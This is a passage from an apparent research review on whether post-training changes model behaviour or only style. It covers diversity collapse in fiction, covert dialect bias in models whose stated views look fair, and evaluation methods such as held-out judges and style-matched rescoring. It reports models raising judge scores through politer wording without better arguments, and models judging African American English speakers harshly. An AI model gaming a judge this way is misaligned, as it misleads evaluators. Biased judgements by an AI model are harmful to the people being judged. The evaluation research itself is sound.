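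This experiment used one small model, and it doesn't show that rewards from a classifier always fail. Darling, for example, helped a model solve more competition problems. Among equal-sized sets of candidate solutions, those that covered more approaches also gave better results, whether the researchers took a majority vote, picked the best candidate, or counted a problem as solved if any candidate was right.

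### Different stories, same shape

A change in behaviour is harder to tell from a change in style in stories than in solutions, because an embedding of a whole story mixes its plot, names and tone. A greater distance between two stories could come from any of these.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, looks at the structure of stories. Emotional arcs and openings still converge after diversity-preserving training, and the paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the reward contains unintended preferences, which training amplifies. For example, if a reward happened to favour stories that open with a description of the weather, an extra reward for unusual words would produce many differently worded descriptions of the weather. Yang's dissertation, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), also measures variety in plot, using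 a story's turning points and emotional intensity.

*Narrative Flattening* by Li and colleagues measures both structure and style. It measures movement between topics, uses a classifier to label the main emotion in each sentence, and uses embeddings trained to represent style separately from content. The table gives results for endings to stories from *The New Yorker*.

| Measure | Human endings | Base model | Final model |
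|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The base model's writing was too dramatic and too varied in style, while the final model's was not dramatic or varied enough. Li and colleagues' percentages don't support their claim that the final model ended up further than the base model from the human level of emotion. On conflict, the final model was 12.5 points too low, while the base model was 27 points too high. The final model was also closer to the human level on surprise and curiosity, and the two models were equally far off on neutral sentences.

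One could see the change as good editing, which also removes excess emotion and makes a style consistent. The study's better argument against this reading is that post-training moved the model furthest from the human endings in *The New Yorker*, the ones that professional editors had worked on.

The model also became less responsive to the story it was continuing. In human endings, the share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity varied by 17.8 percentage points across *The New Yorker*, a set of workshop stories and a free self-publishing site. In the final model's endings, it varied by 3.3 points. This is a behavioural change by the definition above, because the model does much the same thing with very different openings.

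The change in prompt format complicates comparisons with the base model, but it affects the style results less. Li and colleagues sampled five endings for each opening and measured how much their style varied. The variation fell to 83% of the base model's level after supervised fine-tuning and to about 40% after DPO. The two fine-tuned models used the same chat format, so the format can't explain the drop between them.

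A narrower style is consistent with the result in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, where lexical diversity mostly held steady or rose as semantic diversity fell. A writer with one recognisable voice can still have a large vocabulary, so a count of distinct words is a poor measure of the range of voices, as it is of the range of plots.

Emotion also flattens in models other than OLMo, though the size of the effect varies. In Qwen2.5-32B, post-training reduced the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity in *New Yorker* endings from 67.6% to 38.9%. This brought Qwen close to human writers on this measure, whose share was 41%, while OLMo's share fell to about 20%.

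### What a model says and what it decides

The best evidence on whether fine-tuning for neutrality changes a model's behaviour or only its style comes from studies of race rather than party politics. These studies test whether training that improves what a model says about a racial group also changes how it judges members of that group.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models tweets in African American English and the same tweets in standard American English, without mentioning race. They measured which adjectives the models expected to follow "a person who says this tends to be". When the models were asked directly about African Americans, the adjectives they chose had an average favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, of 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, whose training included human feedback.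 The adjectives they linked to the dialect averaged −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than human feedback, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The results still show that a model can describe a group favourably and judge its members harshly.

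*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in GPT-4. On BBQ questions that can't be answered from the information given, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. Yet when it had to pair words with "black" or "white", in one run it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". In another test, it more often recommended candidates with Black names for secretarial jobs and those with white names for executive ones. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased decisions for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

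All of those models are now old. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 later ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with yes-or-no questions about short texts. When only a person's name changed, every model was slightly more likely to call someone with a Black name hireable than someone with a white name, by 3.1 percentage points on average. When only the dialect changed, every model was less likely to call the writer hireable if the text was in African American English, by 30.5 points on average.

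Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easier to audit and left the other largely alone. That fits the results, but the audit included no base models, so it can't show that fine-tuning produced either effect. The dialect test also used only 15 pairs of personal introductions, and models may penalise informal writing of any kind. Hofmann and colleagues checked for this in the older models using Appalachian English and noisy text, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing did not explain their results. Nobody seems to have repeated that check on the newer models.

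Other recent studies find the same split on some questions but not others. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), models showed no bias when asked directly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), three models nearly always rated a speaker as unlikely to get into trouble, whichever dialect the speaker used. But the models often inferred from African American English that the speaker was working-class or had little formal education. That study used only 15 pairs of sentences.

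One attempt to train the dialect bias away shows why the format of a test matters. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models showed more bias when they saw both versions of a tweet together than when they rated them separately, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect was 52% larger.

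The researchers then fine-tuned a small Llama model to give each tweet in African American English the rating it had already given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, as in training, the gap shrank for about half of the traits. When it rated both versions together, the gap grew for more traits than it shrank for. The paper's introduction lists intelligence among the traits that improved, but its results section reports that the gap for intelligence widened. The training seems to have had a partial effect in the trained format and no dependable effect outside it.

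Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect often made the bias worse. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, but the two tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing the model any dialect, whereas Kondapally and colleagues added a label to a tweet already in dialect. A model could describe the group favourably in the first test and still rate the labelled tweet badly in the second.

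### Changing the judge and matching the style

Several tests can help to tell whether a higher score reflects a change in behaviour. Each one rules out a different explanation.

The easiest check is to score the same answers with a held-out judge, in case the model has learned the training judge's quirks. In the mathematics study, the held-out judge measured a loss of variety twice as large as the training judge did. But both judges may share a weakness, such as a bias towards courteous prose.

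To rule that out, an evaluator can rewrite all the answers in one common style before scoring them. In an invented example, a model gets 100 pairs of requests for opposing essays, and the judge passes 60 pairs before training and 85 afterwards. In the pair about a rent cap, the essay in favour makes four arguments. Before training, the only argument in the essay against is that the cap is "a blunt tool that scares off builders". After training, that essay has three polite paragraphs, but its only argument is still that "many thoughtful observers worry a cap may discourage construction".

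The evaluator now has a separate model reduce every essay to a plain list of its claims and the evidence for each, without telling it which essays came from the trained model. The judge then scores the lists.

| What the judge reads | Pairs passed before training | Pairs passed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original essays | 60 | 85 |
| Lists of claims | 58 | 59 |

The lists' scores before and after training differ by one pair in a hundred, which is well within chance, so nearly all of the 25-point gain came from style. On rents, for example, the lists show four claims on one side and one on the other both before and after training. If the lists had scored 58 before training and 80 after, most of the gain would have come from the arguments.

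The rewriting itself needs checking, because the model that does it could drop real arguments or supply missing ones. The evaluator can delete two arguments from a good essay, have the model rewrite it, and see whether the judge still notices that they are missing. The rewriting should also keep any word that changes a claim. For example, it should not turn "a cap may reduce building" into "a cap reduces building", because the evidence may support only one of them.

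The same method works for diversity. An evaluator can reduce sixteen stories to one-line plot summaries and count how many plots there are.

### Changing the task

Paraphrased prompts show whether a model has only learned to recognise the wording of a test. For example, a question about rent caps might be asked in slang, with a spelling mistake, or while the user is drafting a letter to a landlord. Longer conversations show whether the model stays balanced under pressure, for instance when the user rejects its first answer three times. The Llama model fine-tuned on dialect would have looked better if its developers had tested it only on individual tweets.

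Forced choices can distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in how a model discusses a subject, because a model that has to pick one of two job candidates can't soften its answer. Political Consistency Training does well by this standard, since it also shifted Qwen's choices between policies and between lives. But forced choices have the faults of political quizzes, including refusals. In Bai and colleagues' study, models refused about 20% of the decision tests and none of the word-pairing tests, so evaluators have to report refusals separately from balanced decisions.

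Real tasks with checkable results are better still. An evaluator could test neutrality by swapping the applicants' politics in real grant applications and having a model shortlist them. For diversity, the evaluator could count the problems solved or the usable ideas left after people remove duplicates.

These tests are also worth running with reasoning switched on and off. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) measured 15 stereotypes with a word-pairing test scored from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias.

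| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, but Claude's result comes from a single model with its reasoning setting changed. The same Claude can look strongly or mildly biased depending on that setting. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations for neutral words that merely tend to appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause", which suggests that it does not weaken associations in general. Instead, it may give a model the chance to recognise that a question is about stereotypes and apply what it learned in safety training. If so, a test that doesn't appear to be about stereotypes might still reveal the bias.

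### Training again and looking inside

Further fine-tuning shows how durable a change is. An experimenter can train the model on something unrelated, such as cookery questions, and repeat the original tests. Dierking and colleagues' Llama models, for example, kept favouring the trained side of a cultural scale after further training on a different task. If the gain disappears, a company that adapts the model for its own product may lose it without noticing. A gain that survives may still be only a matter of style, because verbal habits can also last, so the repeated tests should include choices and tasks as well as essays.

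Researchers with access to a model's weights can also inspect its internal representations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. This can help explain why two tests disagree. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B on stereotypes that link Black people with weapons, guilt and negative traits. Post-training cut agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1% when the model was asked about them directly. But when the model had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no bias.

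The post-trained model may have read "black" as a colour, so this result may not show that training hid the bias and made it worse. The model gave almost the same result, 93.6%, when the prompts made clear that they meant colours. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure was 38.5%, which is below the level for no bias.

Sun and colleagues used a smaller Llama 3 to test whether the model was interpreting "black" and "white" as races or colours. They copied its internal representation of one of these words from a word-pairing prompt into a new prompt, which asked whether an unnamed word referred to race or colour. In the post-trained model, the copied representation pushed the answer towards colour as strongly as one copied from a prompt explicitly about colours. In the base model, it pushed the answer slightly towards race. When the researchers replaced the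 representation with one taken from the phrase "Race: black and white", stereotyped pairings fell from 97% to 71%.

The intervention is good evidence that how the post-trained model interprets the words affects its answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models blind to race, so their safeguards don't switch on. The results with names suggest a more limited conclusion, that this happens when a word is ambiguous. Some of the 91.4% may also reflect an association with the colour black rather than with Black people. The same doubt applies to GPT-4's eight unpleasant words, but not to its job recommendations, because those used names.

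Inspecting a model's internal representations can't replace testing its behaviour. A model might represent race clearly and still treat people unfairly, and the decision is what matters to a job applicant.

### Is framing part of the substance?

A serious objection to matching style before scoring is that an essay's wording can affect readers' opinions as well as its claims. Two answers could give the same facts but leave readers with different opinions because one says that landlords "exploit" tenants and the other says that they "charge what the market allows". Many of the kinds of slant that the Center for AI Safety's judge checks for are matters of framing. A model that stops using them has improved in a way that readers may care about, even if its claims stay the same. If the style were matched first, the score would not include that improvement.

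The objection is stronger for fiction. Li and colleagues argue that a range of styles is part of the purpose of creative writing, and two writers can tell the same plot so differently that readers would not call the results the same story. The objection is weakest in mathematics, where putting a proof in friendlier words does not change the reasoning.

A more positive tone can also make stereotypes harder to notice. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), models writing in the dialect produced stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing in an extremely positive tone, more positive than that of the human texts used for comparison. A judge that rewarded warmth would score such answers highly, and training on its scores could make the answers warmer without removing the stereotypes.

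Whether a change counts as style or behaviour depends partly on what the answer is for, and readers can help to decide. An evaluator could show the old and new answers about rent caps to people on both sides and ask what each answer claims, whether it is fair, and whether it changed their minds. If the new wording changes their replies, the framing had a real effect, even though the list of claims is the same. If readers see no difference but an LLM judge's scores rise sharply, the change probably affects only those scores. Li and colleagues call this kind of check the most important one missing from their study, since they have not tested whether readers find the flattened endings less compelling.
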